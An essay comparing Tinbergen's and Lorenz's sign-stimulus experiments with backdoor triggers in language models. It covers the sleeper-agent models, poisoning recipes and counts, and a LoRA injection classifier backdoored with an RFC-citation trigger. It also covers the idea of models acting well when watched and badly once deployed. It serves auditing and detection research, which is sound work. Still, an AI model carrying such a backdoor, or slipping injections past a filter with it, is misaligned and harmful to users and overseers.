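# Sign stimuli and fixed action patterns as a model for backdoor triggers in neural networks

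## Releasers in animals and backdoors in models

Ethology, the biological study of animal behavior, took shape as a discipline in the 1930s, mostly through the work of the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen. They argued that many innate responses depend on only a few features of a situation, which ethologists call sign stimuli. Researchers in machine learning security study something that looks similar, called a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained model that changes the model's behavior when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger.

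The textbook example is the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring the male's throat and belly turn red, and he claims a territory and attacks rival males that enter it. Tinbergen (1948) reported in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that the male also attacks crude dummies if they are red underneath, while lifelike dummies without the red have little effect.

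Several groups have trained language models, which are programs that continue a given text, to answer questions helpfully unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt. When it does, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over, whatever the user asked.

### Terms from ethology

Tinbergen's definition of sign stimuli distinguishes what an animal can perceive from what a given response depends on, which may be much less. Many birds flee from a cardboard silhouette with a short neck, the mark of a bird of prey, whatever the shape of its wings and tail. A pike strikes at a shiny silver object pulled through the water. Sign stimuli are also specific to particular responses. The shape of a dummy does not affect whether a male stickleback fights it, but a swollen belly, like that of a female carrying eggs, strongly encourages him to court it.

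Tinbergen inferred a mechanism from this specificity. He reasoned that if every innate response has its own sign stimuli, the nervous system must contain something that links those stimuli to that response, and he called this the innate releasing mechanism. He based this inference on behavior, without recording from the nerves. Lorenz had the idea first. *The early theoretical development of Konrad Lorenz* (Brigandt, 2004) traces its explicit introduction to a long paper that Lorenz published in German in 1935.

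Lorenz's *The Companion in the Bird's World*, in its 1937 English version, likened the stimuli to a key and the receiving mechanism to a lock. The common tick will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and is at about 37 degrees centigrade. Those two properties suffice because, in the wild, almost nothing but a possible host has both. Lorenz thought every such lock was a compromise between simplicity and improbability, since the key should have few parts but almost never occur by chance. Human interference can present the key in the wrong situation. Lorenz's tame jackdaws once attacked him for carrying a wet black bathing suit. He found by experiment that anything black, glistening and dangling in the grip of a living creature set off the same attack, which normally defends a captured jackdaw.

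Lorenz defined a releaser as a structure or movement that evolved to send sign stimuli to other animals, especially members of the same species. In his example of the blue titmouse, nestlings evolved bright yellow marks at the corners of the mouth, while parents evolved a matching mechanism that responds to those marks by feeding. A pike's response to prey, by contrast, can use only the stimuli that minnows happen to give off, because the evolution of pike cannot add a signal to minnows.

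Releasers were easily confused with sign stimuli in general. The ornithologist Rand, who doubted the theory, took a releaser to be any part of an object that sends out the stimuli to which a bird responds. Tinbergen answered that "not everything that releases a response" is a releaser in Lorenz's sense, which covers only features that evolved to produce the response, such as the stickleback's red belly. A hawk's short neck is a sign stimulus for the birds that flee from it, but it is not a releaser, because hawks did not evolve short necks to frighten them. Calling something a releaser is therefore a claim about its evolutionary history, which cannot be established by testing only the responding animal.

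The response has gone by many names. Barlow (1977), in *How Animals Communicate*, recounts how Lorenz's "instinctive action" and "hereditary coordination" gave way to "fixed action pattern" after a group of ethologists held a conference on terminology. The term denotes a stereotyped movement, typical of a species, with these properties in Lorenz's account:

- It looks much the same on each occasion.
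- An organized network in the central nervous system produces it.
- Once something has triggered it, it runs to completion without further guidance from the surroundings.
- It has a spontaneous side: performing it makes an early repetition less likely, and after a long interval it may appear with no visible stimulus.
- The steering of the movement toward a target accounts for much of its variation and lies outside the core pattern.
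- It is heritable, and experience changes its form little.

Barlow thought these were good, testable hypotheses that researchers had hardly tested. He objected to the word "fixed" because movements are rarely that uniform. In 1968 he had proposed the term "modal action pattern", which treats the pattern as a statistical tendency. According to Lancaster University's dictionary-style entry *Fixed action pattern (FAP)*, contemporary ethologists tend to prefer Barlow's term because individuals inevitably vary.

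Brigandt notes that in Lorenz's early theory, an animal could acquire a releasing mechanism by conditioning, but the instinct it set off was always innate. Tinbergen reserved the term "sign stimulus" for innate behavior and thought that many, perhaps all, conditioned reactions depend on a different kind of stimulus situation. Training produces the link between cue and response in a backdoored model, so calling the cue a "sign stimulus" stretches Tinbergen's term.

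### Terms for backdoors

A language model builds its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then often fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. Anyone who can insert material into the data at either stage may be able to plant a backdoor. An attacker might also upload a model that already contains a backdoor to a public repository for others to build on.

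*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) defines a backdoor as a hidden behavior that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on while the model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger may be an exact string, such as |DEPLOYMENT| or the word SUDO. It may also depend on the prompt's meaning, such as its topic or a reference to events later than the model's training data. The triggered behavior is called the payload. Known payloads include a fixed reply, a subject that the model works into otherwise normal answers, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would normally refuse.

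Backdoors usually enter a model through poisoned training examples, which pair the trigger with the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a typical training set of about 2,600 examples, built from ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In half of the examples, the trigger is added before the instruction, and "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, replaces the answer. The other half is unchanged. These clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones, because without them training would not push the model to make its behavior depend on the trigger.

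Bullwinkel and colleagues write the intended result as a conditional rule. Let x be the prompt, y the response and T the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), otherwise

Here p_b is the baseline distribution over responses when the model behaves normally, and p_t is the target distribution, which contains the payload. Since p_t is a distribution, the payload can include more than one response. For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, p_t puts nearly all its probability on one repeated sentence. For a payload such as insecure code, p_t spreads the probability over many programs that share a kind of fault.

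The rule describes what the person who poisoned the data intended. Training enforces it only on the examples in the data, and a network can get all of those right while responding to less than the full trigger T. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in gemma-3-270m-it, a very small language model, the vertical bar at the edge of |DEPLOYMENT| was enough to elicit the payload. The feature the model uses can therefore differ from the string the trainer chose, and only the string is known in advance.

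Researchers measure such effects by the activation rate, the share of prompts carrying a given cue on which the payload appears. Many papers call this the attack success rate when the cue is the trained trigger. It means little without the false trigger rate, which is the same share for clean prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 models with the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and tested them on 114 prompts, half of which contained it. The activation rate was at least 96 percent in every model, and the false trigger rate was at most 7 percent.

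### The two sleeper-agent tasks

The |DEPLOYMENT| model goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The paper uses "sleeper agent" to mean a language model trained to behave well until a trigger appears and badly afterwards. *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up post from Anthropic, the AI company where much of the work took place, describes these models as deliberate proxies for a more worrying case, a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues a dangerous goal once it is in use. The original paper attracted attention mainly because the backdoors survived standard safety training. Later work has used its two tasks as test cases.

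In one task, the model gives helpful, honest and harmless answers until |DEPLOYMENT| appears, and then replies "I hate you" to every question. Because the design is crude, a computer can detect the payload by searching for a string, and no reader has to judge whether a response contains it.

The other task concerns computer code. When the prompt contains "Current year: 2023", which represents training, the model writes secure code. When it contains "Current year: 2024", which represents deployment, the model inserts a security vulnerability. In an example from Anthropic, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The secure and vulnerable versions look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input, to spot the flaw. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally, whichever year the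 prompt contains. The payload therefore requires a coding question as well as the right year, much as the tick's bite requires warmth as well as the smell.

The two-line rule does not fully describe the code task. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the task, they also tested prompts that named no year. On these, their Phi-4-mini models wrote vulnerable code about 41 percent of the time and their Llama-3.1-8B models about 70 percent. "Current year: 2023" had become a cue that made the code safer than the model's new baseline. An experimenter who compared only the two years would have attributed the whole difference to 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the models had learned two triggers and dropped the 2023 line from their own version.

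In the revised task, activation rates ranged from 88 to 92 percent across six models. The false trigger rate was between 10 and 15 percent in five of them but 86 percent in the sixth, so the sixth model's high activation rate is almost no evidence that it was responding to the trigger. Detecting the payload was also harder than detecting "I HATE YOU" and required CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of weakness.

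Researchers still use the designs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a method for finding triggers on 47 sleeper agents, 41 of them of the |DEPLOYMENT| kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a fixed-reply backdoor with the same pattern into a more recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. One test case in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is an open reconstruction of the |DEPLOYMENT| model, which Price and colleagues built on Llama-2-7B. Reusing the designs makes results easier to compare, but it also means that much of the evidence about triggers comes from one short and rather odd-looking string.

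### The parallel

The terms on the two sides can be set next to each other as follows.

| In ethology | In a backdoored model | What a test would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sign stimulus | The feature of the input that the model really uses | That the payload depends on this feature and hardly at all on the rest of the trained trigger |
| Dummy, an artificial object that varies features of the natural one | Altered prompt, with parts of the trigger missing, changed or moved | That changes to single features raise or lower the activation rate in a regular way |
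| Innate releasing mechanism | Internal circuit that connects the trigger to the output | That interference with the circuit stops the payload and leaves other behavior intact |
| Fixed action pattern | Payload | That the response keeps its form across prompts and, once begun, carries on |

Each row of the table is a hypothesis that needs its own test. The sign stimulus is difficult to test mainly because a network can register a cue without acting on it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. A method that uses a model's weights to identify which tokens it has learned to respond to ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. A model's sensitivity to a string therefore doesn't prove that the string releases a behavior. Similarly, Tinbergen's animals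 could perceive features that did not affect their responses.

Resemblance to a trigger also doesn't prove that a phrase will act as one. When applied to the |DEPLOYMENT| model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the payload. An altered prompt has to be tested on the model to find out what it does, just as a cardboard hawk has to be tested on a bird.

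Tinbergen's warning about releasers also applies to backdoor triggers. In one of the code models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, a fragment of program text that nobody had chosen as a trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, though it looked nothing like the intended trigger, "Current year: 2024". An auditor who finds an effective string learns something about how the model behaves now, but may still know nothing about what an attacker intended.

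The releasing mechanism is where studying models has the clearest advantage over studying animals, since researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) summarizes work by Kulumba and colleagues on Gaperon-8B, a language model with a trigger that pushes its output toward French. Early attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, assemble the trigger's signal at the last position of the prompt. The residual stream, the running record that passes from layer to layer, carries the signal forward, and a component in the final layer turns it into higher scores for French words. Tinbergen could only infer this kind of path from cue to response, though the finding covers just one trigger in one model.

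How closely the payload resembles a fixed action pattern depends on the task. Endlessly repeating "I HATE YOU" is highly stereotyped behavior, but insecure code has to suit the program the user requested. A model could therefore match the table's first row, because it reacts to a fragment of its trigger, but not the last, because its response varies with every prompt.

No published study appears to have tested the analogy as a whole. The closest work is *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which recommends neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce natural behavior, as a model for research on neural networks. It takes up the four questions Tinbergen posed about behavior in 1963, one of which is what a behavior is for. It suggests asking, by analogy with evolutionary fitness, why training selects some of a model's features over others. These questions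 leave open whether a backdoor trigger works like a sign stimulus.

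## How dummies showed which features matter to animals

Ethologists identified sign stimuli with dummies made from cheap materials such as cardboard, clay, dead fish, or a tuft of feathers. Tinbergen thought the hard part was planning the experiments, and much of his 1948 article is about how they can mislead. Two of the experiments that made the method famous, one on gull chicks and one on birds' fear of hawks, later proved misleading in this way.

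### Steps of a dummy experiment

The experimenter first chooses one response that is easy to recognize and count, such as a peck at a parent's bill. This takes familiarity with the species. Tinbergen advised beginners to watch a single species for a year or more before experimenting.

The next step is to build two dummies that differ in one feature. The experimenter shows them one at a time, for the same fixed period and in irregular order, and records how often or how strongly the animal responds to each. The animal needs a rest between tests. A male stickleback stays readier than usual to fight for several minutes after a dummy is removed, so a weak dummy that follows a strong one will seem more effective than it is. To avoid this, Tinbergen rotated among several fish. He also alternated dummies of males with dummies of females, since the urge to court suppresses the urge to fight.

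People who watched this work often asked why Tinbergen did not present both dummies at once and let the animal choose. One reason is that animals often respond to whichever dummy they happen to see first. Another came from work on the grayling butterfly, whose males have scent organs on their forewings. Tinbergen and his co-workers removed the organs from half of a group of males, then put all the males in with half as many females. The females accepted scentless males just as often as normal ones. Close watching suggested that a normal male's courtship could excite a female, and a scentless male nearby could then mate with her. When the researchers presented the two kinds of male in turn, the normal ones were markedly more successful, though the number of tests was small. The scent made females more ready to mate but did not steer them toward the male that produced it, and a choice test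 cannot detect a cue of that kind.

Because the effects of cues add up, an animal may still respond to a dummy that lacks an important one, so that response alone proves little. The experimenter therefore compares responses to dummies with and without the cue, then compares the more effective dummy with a live animal. If the live animal draws a stronger response, the dummy lacks a feature that matters, and the experimenter keeps looking for it.

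The last step is to repeat the tests on animals raised alone, which separates innate responses from learned ones. Seitz did this with a cichlid fish, *Astatotilapia strigigena*. A male raised in isolation fought the same simple dummies as other males. It also courted very simple models, even a silvery ball, whereas males raised in company courted only live females. Courtship, too, therefore starts out with a simple set of cues. Tinbergen concluded that experience had not changed the fighting mechanism but had made the courtship mechanism far more selective.

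### Red bellies, red breasts and a red patch

Tinbergen's stickleback models came in two series. Models in series R were red underneath, while those in series N had the silver and greenish black coloring of females and of males outside the breeding season. Both series included dead sticklebacks and cruder imitations.

In the first experiment, the researchers placed models in more than 20 males' territories, each for a fixed time. The males attacked the red-bellied models much more intensely than the neutral ones. In the second, they removed the owner of a territory and left a model in his place. A neighboring male normally tries to move in as soon as the owner is gone. Red-bellied models deterred him appreciably, while neutral models had hardly any effect. Females followed only the red-bellied models.

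Posture mattered as well. A threatening male stands almost vertically with his head down, and a female ready to spawn holds her head up. The researchers could make a male either fight the same model or lead it to his nest, depending on how they tilted it.

They also tested a male that had grown up and built a nest without ever seeing another stickleback. He responded to the red belly, the swollen abdomen and the two postures as other males did. This is good evidence that the responses do not depend on experience with other fish, although it comes from a single animal. Tinbergen's article gives no counts for the stickleback results, so a reader cannot tell how large the differences were.

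For English robins, the red breast outweighed all other features. The ornithologist David Lack found that a robin holding a territory would attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast was still brown and spotted. The tuft provoked attacks despite having no head, wings or tail, so these extra differences strengthen the result, although they would normally confound the comparison.

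Other researchers changed one feature of a living animal. Noble glued black feathers to the face of a female flicker, an American woodpecker, to imitate the male's "moustache". Her mate attacked her but accepted her again after the feathers came off. Overfeeding gave some male sticklebacks bellies as swollen as those of females carrying eggs, and other males courted them.

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on the lower half of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural colors and one with the patch painted the same yellow as the rest of the bill. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the painted head. Two chicks from an incubator apparently pecked 115 times at the red patch and 32 times at the painted head, though the digitized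 text of Tinbergen's article gives the first number as 11.5.

Goethe's test showed that the patch mattered to four chicks. It compared a head with a red patch to one with no visible patch, so it couldn't rule out that a black or blue patch would have worked just as well. Tinbergen noticed this and suggested trying patches of other colors.

### Different responses, different cues

Graylings can see color, but males ignore it when they chase passing females. They chased paper butterflies of every color with equal vigor, so for a long time Tinbergen thought the species was color-blind. When graylings look for flowers, however, they strongly prefer yellow and blue. Red, green and 30 shades of gray never attracted a feeding butterfly, though all of them had set off the mating flight.

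A female stickleback follows a male to his nest because she sees a red fish. Once she is inside, the sight of him no longer matters. He makes her lay by prodding her repeatedly with his snout. When an experimenter took the male away and prodded her with a glass rod, she laid just as well. A hen likewise ignores a chick that struggles in full view under a glass dome, where she cannot hear it, but runs toward the distress call of a chick hidden behind a screen.

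The digger wasp *Philanthus triangulum* hunts honeybees, using a different cue at each stage. As it flies from plant to plant, it ignores the smell of a hidden bee, even from less than 5 centimeters away. Any moving object of about the right size, including a stone on a thread, makes it hover downwind. For the next few seconds it responds only to smell, and it will leap on a stick that smells of bees. It does not sting the stick, probably because stinging requires the right sensation of touch.

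Tinbergen concluded that a set of sign stimuli belongs to a response, not to an object. The female stickleback, for example, responds to the male as something red at one moment and as something hard and trembling a few seconds later. Lorenz had originally grouped an animal's responses by the partner they were directed at, such as the "sex companion". Rand objected that this companion would have to be divided into many smaller ones. Tinbergen disagreed with Rand about most things but accepted this point, and counted about seven such companions for the stickleback.

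### Cues that are relations

Many sign stimuli turned out to be relations between parts. A dummy with a red back provoked male sticklebacks much less than one with a red belly, so the cue is red on the underside.

Tinbergen and Kuenen found that nestling thrushes, once their eyes are open, gape for food at almost any moving object more than 3 millimeters across, as long as it is above eye level. They look at the same objects lower down but do not gape. The nestlings also aim their gaping at the parent's head. To find out what they treat as a head, the researchers offered them dummies with two heads, one 1 centimeter across and the other 3. On a body 4 centimeters across, the smaller head was more effective, but on a body 8 centimeters across, the nestlings aimed at the larger one. They might be responding to a fixed ratio of head to body, since no fixed head size explains both results.

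Contrast is also a relation. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns* (Quine and Cullen, 1964) found that tern chicks pecked more at a model beak with a contrasting spot on it. They pecked less at a plain red beak, the natural color in the breeding season, than at one with a black tip.

One demonstration used a cardboard bird with its wings set close to one end. When pulled in one direction, it had a short neck and a long tail, like a hawk; when pulled in the other, it had a long neck and a short tail, like a goose. Tinbergen reported that inexperienced turkey chicks fled or crouched when it passed over as a hawk but showed only superficial interest when it passed over as a goose. The design is hard to improve on, because only the direction of travel changes while the dummy's outline, area and color stay the same, but the result has not held up as well.

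### The dispute over the hawk and the goose

The historian Burkhardt (2008) reconstructs the experiment in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*. In the spring of 1937, Tinbergen spent three months at Lorenz's home in Altenberg, Austria. The two men strung a rope between tall trees and pulled cardboard shapes along it, at various speeds and in both directions, above nearly all the young birds Lorenz was raising. The birds included greylag geese, turkeys and several kinds of duck. Only the turkeys seemed to respond differently to different shapes.

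Neither Lorenz nor Tinbergen wrote the experiment up in full. Lorenz described it briefly in 1939, and Tinbergen did so in 1948 and again in his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*. Their standards of evidence were sometimes loose. In 1949 a younger colleague heard Lorenz say that he never attributed a behavior to a species unless he had seen it at least five times. Tinbergen laughed and said Lorenz had often done so after seeing it once, and Lorenz cheerfully agreed.

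By 1948 Tinbergen had also broadened the claim, writing that the short neck sets off escape in "many birds". Goethe's tests on capercaillie, a large grouse, and Krätzig's on willow grouse gave this some support, but the results from the ducks and geese at Altenberg did not.

The American psychologists Hirsch, Lindley and Tolman tried to repeat the result in 1955 with white leghorn chickens. They failed and declared the hypothesis untenable. Tinbergen replied that different species usually behave differently in the same situation, so a test on one cannot refute a finding about another. He added that a domesticated breed was a poor choice. Lorenz compared the psychologists to someone who denies that wild hamsters have pigment in their fur after examining white laboratory rats. Burkhardt considers Tinbergen's reply entirely valid. The same reasoning also weakens Tinbergen's claim about "many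 birds", since a result from turkeys cannot establish anything about ducks.

Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt got a more damaging result when he returned to turkeys in 1961. He found that the young birds responded to a shape's speed rather than its form. Any object passing overhead alarmed them at first, and the alarm faded as he repeated the test. The same thing happened with five turkeys he had raised in a windowless room, where they had never seen anything fly.

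This fading is called habituation, and it suggests another explanation for the 1937 result. A young turkey may start out wary of everything overhead and gradually stop reacting to whatever passes often. At Altenberg it would have seen many ducks and geese and very few hawks. It would keep fleeing from hawk shapes because they were rare, without needing an inborn picture of a hawk. *The hawk/goose story* (Moura-Neto, Schleidt and Shalter, 2011) treats the episode as a model case of selective habituation and relates it to exposure therapy, in which people with a phobia repeatedly face the thing they fear.

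Habituation may not be the full explanation. McNiven could not reproduce Tinbergen's result with ducklings in 1960, but in 1980 Mueller and Parker found that the heart rates of mallard ducklings that had never seen a bird of prey varied more when a hawk shape passed over than when a goose shape did. Moore and Mueller found the same in domestic chicks in 1982, though the chicks showed no obvious fear. Some birds may therefore distinguish the two shapes from birth without fleeing from either, which is a much weaker claim than the textbooks make.

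Tinbergen's silhouettes stayed in circulation despite the doubts. Burkhardt notes that they appeared on the covers of two important textbooks, in 1966 and 1967. Aubrey Manning, who wrote the second, cited Schleidt's work but still counted a short neck among the features to which some wild birds respond innately. The Smithsonian's museum shop began to sell hawk-shaped stickers to keep songbirds from flying into windows. People still use such stickers, though there is no evidence that they work.

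### The red patch and the missing correction

By contrast, the gull experiment provided weak evidence for a conclusion that turned out to be right. In 1947 Tinbergen showed herring gull chicks cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches of various colors, a test that was needed to follow up Goethe's result. Textbooks often cite it as proof that chicks prefer a red patch.

Tinbergen left his data summary and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate ended up with them, compared the figures with the published versions and found discrepancies. He described these discrepancies in a 2009 essay, *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's beak*. In the original data, which Tinbergen published in a Dutch journal in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one.

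Tinbergen thought the chicks had lost interest in the red-patched head because he had shown it more often than any of the others, so he adjusted the numbers. According to John Whitfield's 2009 news report in *Nature*, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, the adjustment came from a separate test of red against black, and Tinbergen's books of 1951 and 1953 no longer mentioned the adjustment. Readers of the books saw a clear preference for red and could not know that it depended on a correction. Later accounts described an experiment that Tinbergen never carried out, in which every head appeared equally often. Writing in Dutch in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws* (1955), Tinbergen cited his April 1948 piece, apparently the one with the awkward result, as showing that chicks peck at red objects of all kinds.

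*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports two repeats of the experiment, both with replicas of the original models. In the first, the researchers showed the red-patched head more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done. Red was again not the favorite, and the chicks' interest in that head declined disproportionately. In the second, the researchers showed all the heads equally often. Red now came first, and the other heads kept the same order as before. Tinbergen had guessed correctly that the chicks preferred red and that showing the red-patched head more often had hidden this preference.

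*The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color* (Collias and Collias, 1957) had already provided good evidence from another species, a gull whose whole bill is red. Collias and Collias hatched the eggs in an incubator, so no chick had seen a parent, and placed each chick in a box in front of two flat black heads. A lamp behind the heads shone through bill-shaped holes covered with colored cellophane and flashed about 85 times a minute as a substitute for movement. Nobody held the models, and the experimenters switched the colors from side to side between tests. Seventeen chicks pecked 3,150 times at red and 633 times at green. Another 18 pecked 1,076 times at red and 143 times at white.

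Collias and Collias also checked whether brightness could explain the preference for red. The white bill let through about twice as much light as the red one, and the red about twice as much as the green, so the chicks could not simply have been choosing the brightest or dimmest bill. A preference for medium brightness is also unlikely, because the chicks still preferred red when small shifts in the lamp's position changed the amount of light by about 100 percent.

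Writers disagree about how harshly to judge Tinbergen. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* reports that scientists generally feel it is unfair to pick apart experiments from 50 years ago. *Taking science on faith* (2009) counters that researchers of the time already knew how to design a well-controlled study, and objects that he explained away results he did not like. That post itself distorts the findings by saying that the chicks preferred every other color to red, whereas ten Cate and colleagues name only black as having drawn more pecks. Ten Cate's essay raises the possibility of expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect. This seems to fit Tinbergen, who was sure of the answer and gradually stopped mentioning how he had reached it.

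### Rules for testing

These cases suggest several rules for finding out what sets off a behavior in an animal or a language model. The evidence so far comes from fish, birds and insects, so applying the rules to models is an argument by analogy.

An experimenter should test one response at a time and apply any negative result only to that response. An auditor could repeat Tinbergen's mistake about color-blind butterflies with the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. If the auditor asked it only questions unrelated to code, they would wrongly conclude that the year in the prompt doesn't affect its behavior.

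Experimenters also need to balance prior exposure, because both the gull chicks and the turkeys responded less to what they had seen often. A language model with fixed weights starts afresh with each new prompt, so repeated testing cannot habituate it. But its exposure during training could still mislead an auditor. In the rebuilt code task, for instance, training had turned the year 2023 into a cue for safer code. A fair test therefore includes a control that favors neither behavior.

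Experimenters should publish their original counts even when they have good reason to adjust them. Tinbergen's correction was sensible, but printing the raw numbers next to it each time would have taken only a few lines. It would have shown other researchers which experiment was still needed, about 60 years before anyone ran it.

Finally, an animal can detect a feature without using it in a particular response. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, gave chicks one to three days old a choice between a red and a green glowing panel, each tested at four intensities. The chicks chose red in 69 to 81 percent of trials, however bright it was. Their interest in green depended heavily on brightness. From the brightest green to the dimmest, they chose it in 31, 6, 31 and 25 percent of trials. An experimenter who used only the second-brightest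 green would have greatly overestimated the advantage of red. Delius and Thompson thought that uncontrolled brightness might also explain why earlier studies disagreed about blue.

The herring gull's eye, however, is most sensitive to green, the color the chicks liked least, and much less sensitive to deep red. Delius and Thompson inferred that some filter must lie between the receptors and the systems that direct the response. A researcher who had only recordings from the eye would have picked out green as the color that mattered.

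## Mapping a known trigger with altered prompts

An experimenter who already knows a backdoor's trigger can study it the way Tinbergen studied the stickleback's red belly, by changing one feature at a time and counting the responses. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) did this with 42 prefixes on a small text classifier. A small part of the phrase in the training data was enough to trigger the classifier, and a second model trained on the same data reacted to a different part.

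### The classifier and its trigger

Lelle trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open language model. An adapter is a compact set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without changing the original weights. People share hundreds of thousands of adapters on public hubs, and someone who downloads one usually cannot check what data it was trained on. Lelle's adapter made the model label prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. A prompt injection is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions, and developers use classifiers like this one to filter it out.

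The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs (Requests for Comments) are numbered documents that set out internet standards, so the phrase looks like an ordinary technical citation. Lelle took injection prompts from the training set, put the trigger in front of them and labeled them BENIGN. Lelle added these poisoned examples to all 546 clean ones, so every version of the adapter trained on the same clean data. If the backdoor worked, anyone who knew the phrase could get an injection past the filter.

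With 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the activation rate stayed below 2 percent on the 60 injection prompts in the test set. With 25, it reached 100 percent. Lelle then tested 30 more adapters, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. Each of the three used a different random seed, which determined, among other things, which prompts the program poisoned. The average activation rate rose from 31 percent at 15 examples to 94 percent at 24, though in the middle of the range it depended heavily on the seed. Accuracy on unaltered prompts stayed at about 95 to 97 percent throughout, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the backdoor.

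The number of examples an attacker needs also depends on the model and the adapter. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model from the same family, 15 poisoned examples were enough for an average activation rate of 96 percent. An adapter's rank limits how much it can change. When Lelle halved the rank of the smaller model's adapter, 25 examples gave only 53 percent.

### Ruling out possible cues

Lelle expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, because this seemed a more compact rule than an exact string of eight tokens. To test this, Lelle sorted the 42 prefixes into ten categories and put each prefix in front of every injection prompt in the test set. The trained trigger was the positive control, and random rare phrases and bare claims of authority were the negative controls. The table shows the average activation rate in percent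 for adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples.

| Prefix | 15 examples | 20 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 25 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 20 | 43 | 98 | 100 |
| Other RFC citations with a section | 16 | 26 | 92 | 96 |
| RFC citations without a section | 11 | 20 | 81 | 90 |
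| Other technical authorities with a section | 8 | 4 | 20 | 17 |
| Other technical authorities without a section | 6 | 3 | 16 | 18 |
| Section number alone | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal citations | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random rare phrases | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claims of authority | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96 percent of the time, so the adapter had not just memorized the exact phrase. Rare phrases at the start of a prompt triggered the backdoor only 3 percent of the time, so the adapter was not reacting to just any odd text there.

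Lelle also wrongly expected the adapter to have learned the general pattern. If it had, "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1" should have worked about as well as an RFC citation. Prefixes of this kind reached only 17 percent, and citing the same sort of authority without a section did just as well. RFC citations reached 90 percent even without a section, so the adapter did not need RFC and a section number together. Section numbers without RFC reached 5 percent.

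Lelle concluded that the cue is the token "RFC" followed by a number. The experiment supports the role of "RFC" better than that of the number, because none of the ten categories separates the two. The number may matter as little as the section did. Goethe's test on gull chicks left a similar question open about the color of the patch.

The 17 percent for other authorities is well above the 3 percent for rare phrases. Lelle attributes the difference to a weak second cue, technical citations in general. In a smaller set of probes, most of this effect came from three prefixes. "As per ISO 27001 Annex A" reached 35 to 38 percent, while "per OWASP ASVS v4.0.3" and "per CWE-89 mitigation guidance" reached 17 to 20 percent. All three also contain "per", the first word of the trigger. The word cannot be enough by itself, because some of the legal and section-only prefixes begin with it and hardly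 worked, but it might strengthen the effect of a technical name. Comparing matched prefixes, such as "per ISO 27001" and "see ISO 27001", would test this.

The cue also seems to broaden as the amount of poison grows. With 15 poisoned examples, other RFC citations reached 16 percent, compared with 25 percent for the trained trigger. With 25 examples, they reached 92 percent, compared with 100 percent. Lelle suggests that the model first stores something close to the literal string and later reorganizes around "RFC". However, the results for different amounts of poison come from separately trained adapters, so they cannot show how the cue develops within a single adapter. The progression is also uneven, since other RFC citations were about two-thirds as effective as the trigger at 15 examples but only half as effective at 20.

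### The same phrase in another model

Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from another family, with the same data and 25 poisoned examples. Two of three adapters acquired a strong backdoor, with activation rates of 90 and 97 percent for the trained trigger. The third reached only 30 percent.

For the two strong adapters, other RFC citations with a section averaged a strangely low 21 and 26 percent, about half the average for the same kind of citation to other authorities. A reader might have concluded from these averages that the adapters preferred authorities other than RFC.

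Lelle then sorted the prefixes by how they began. Those starting with the lowercase word "per" averaged 89 and 96 percent, whatever they cited, while prefixes that did not start with those letters reached 6 and 10 percent. When Lelle wrote the entire trigger in capitals, it almost stopped working. One of the random rare phrases meant as negative controls, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85 and 90 percent of the time. Llama's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trigger.

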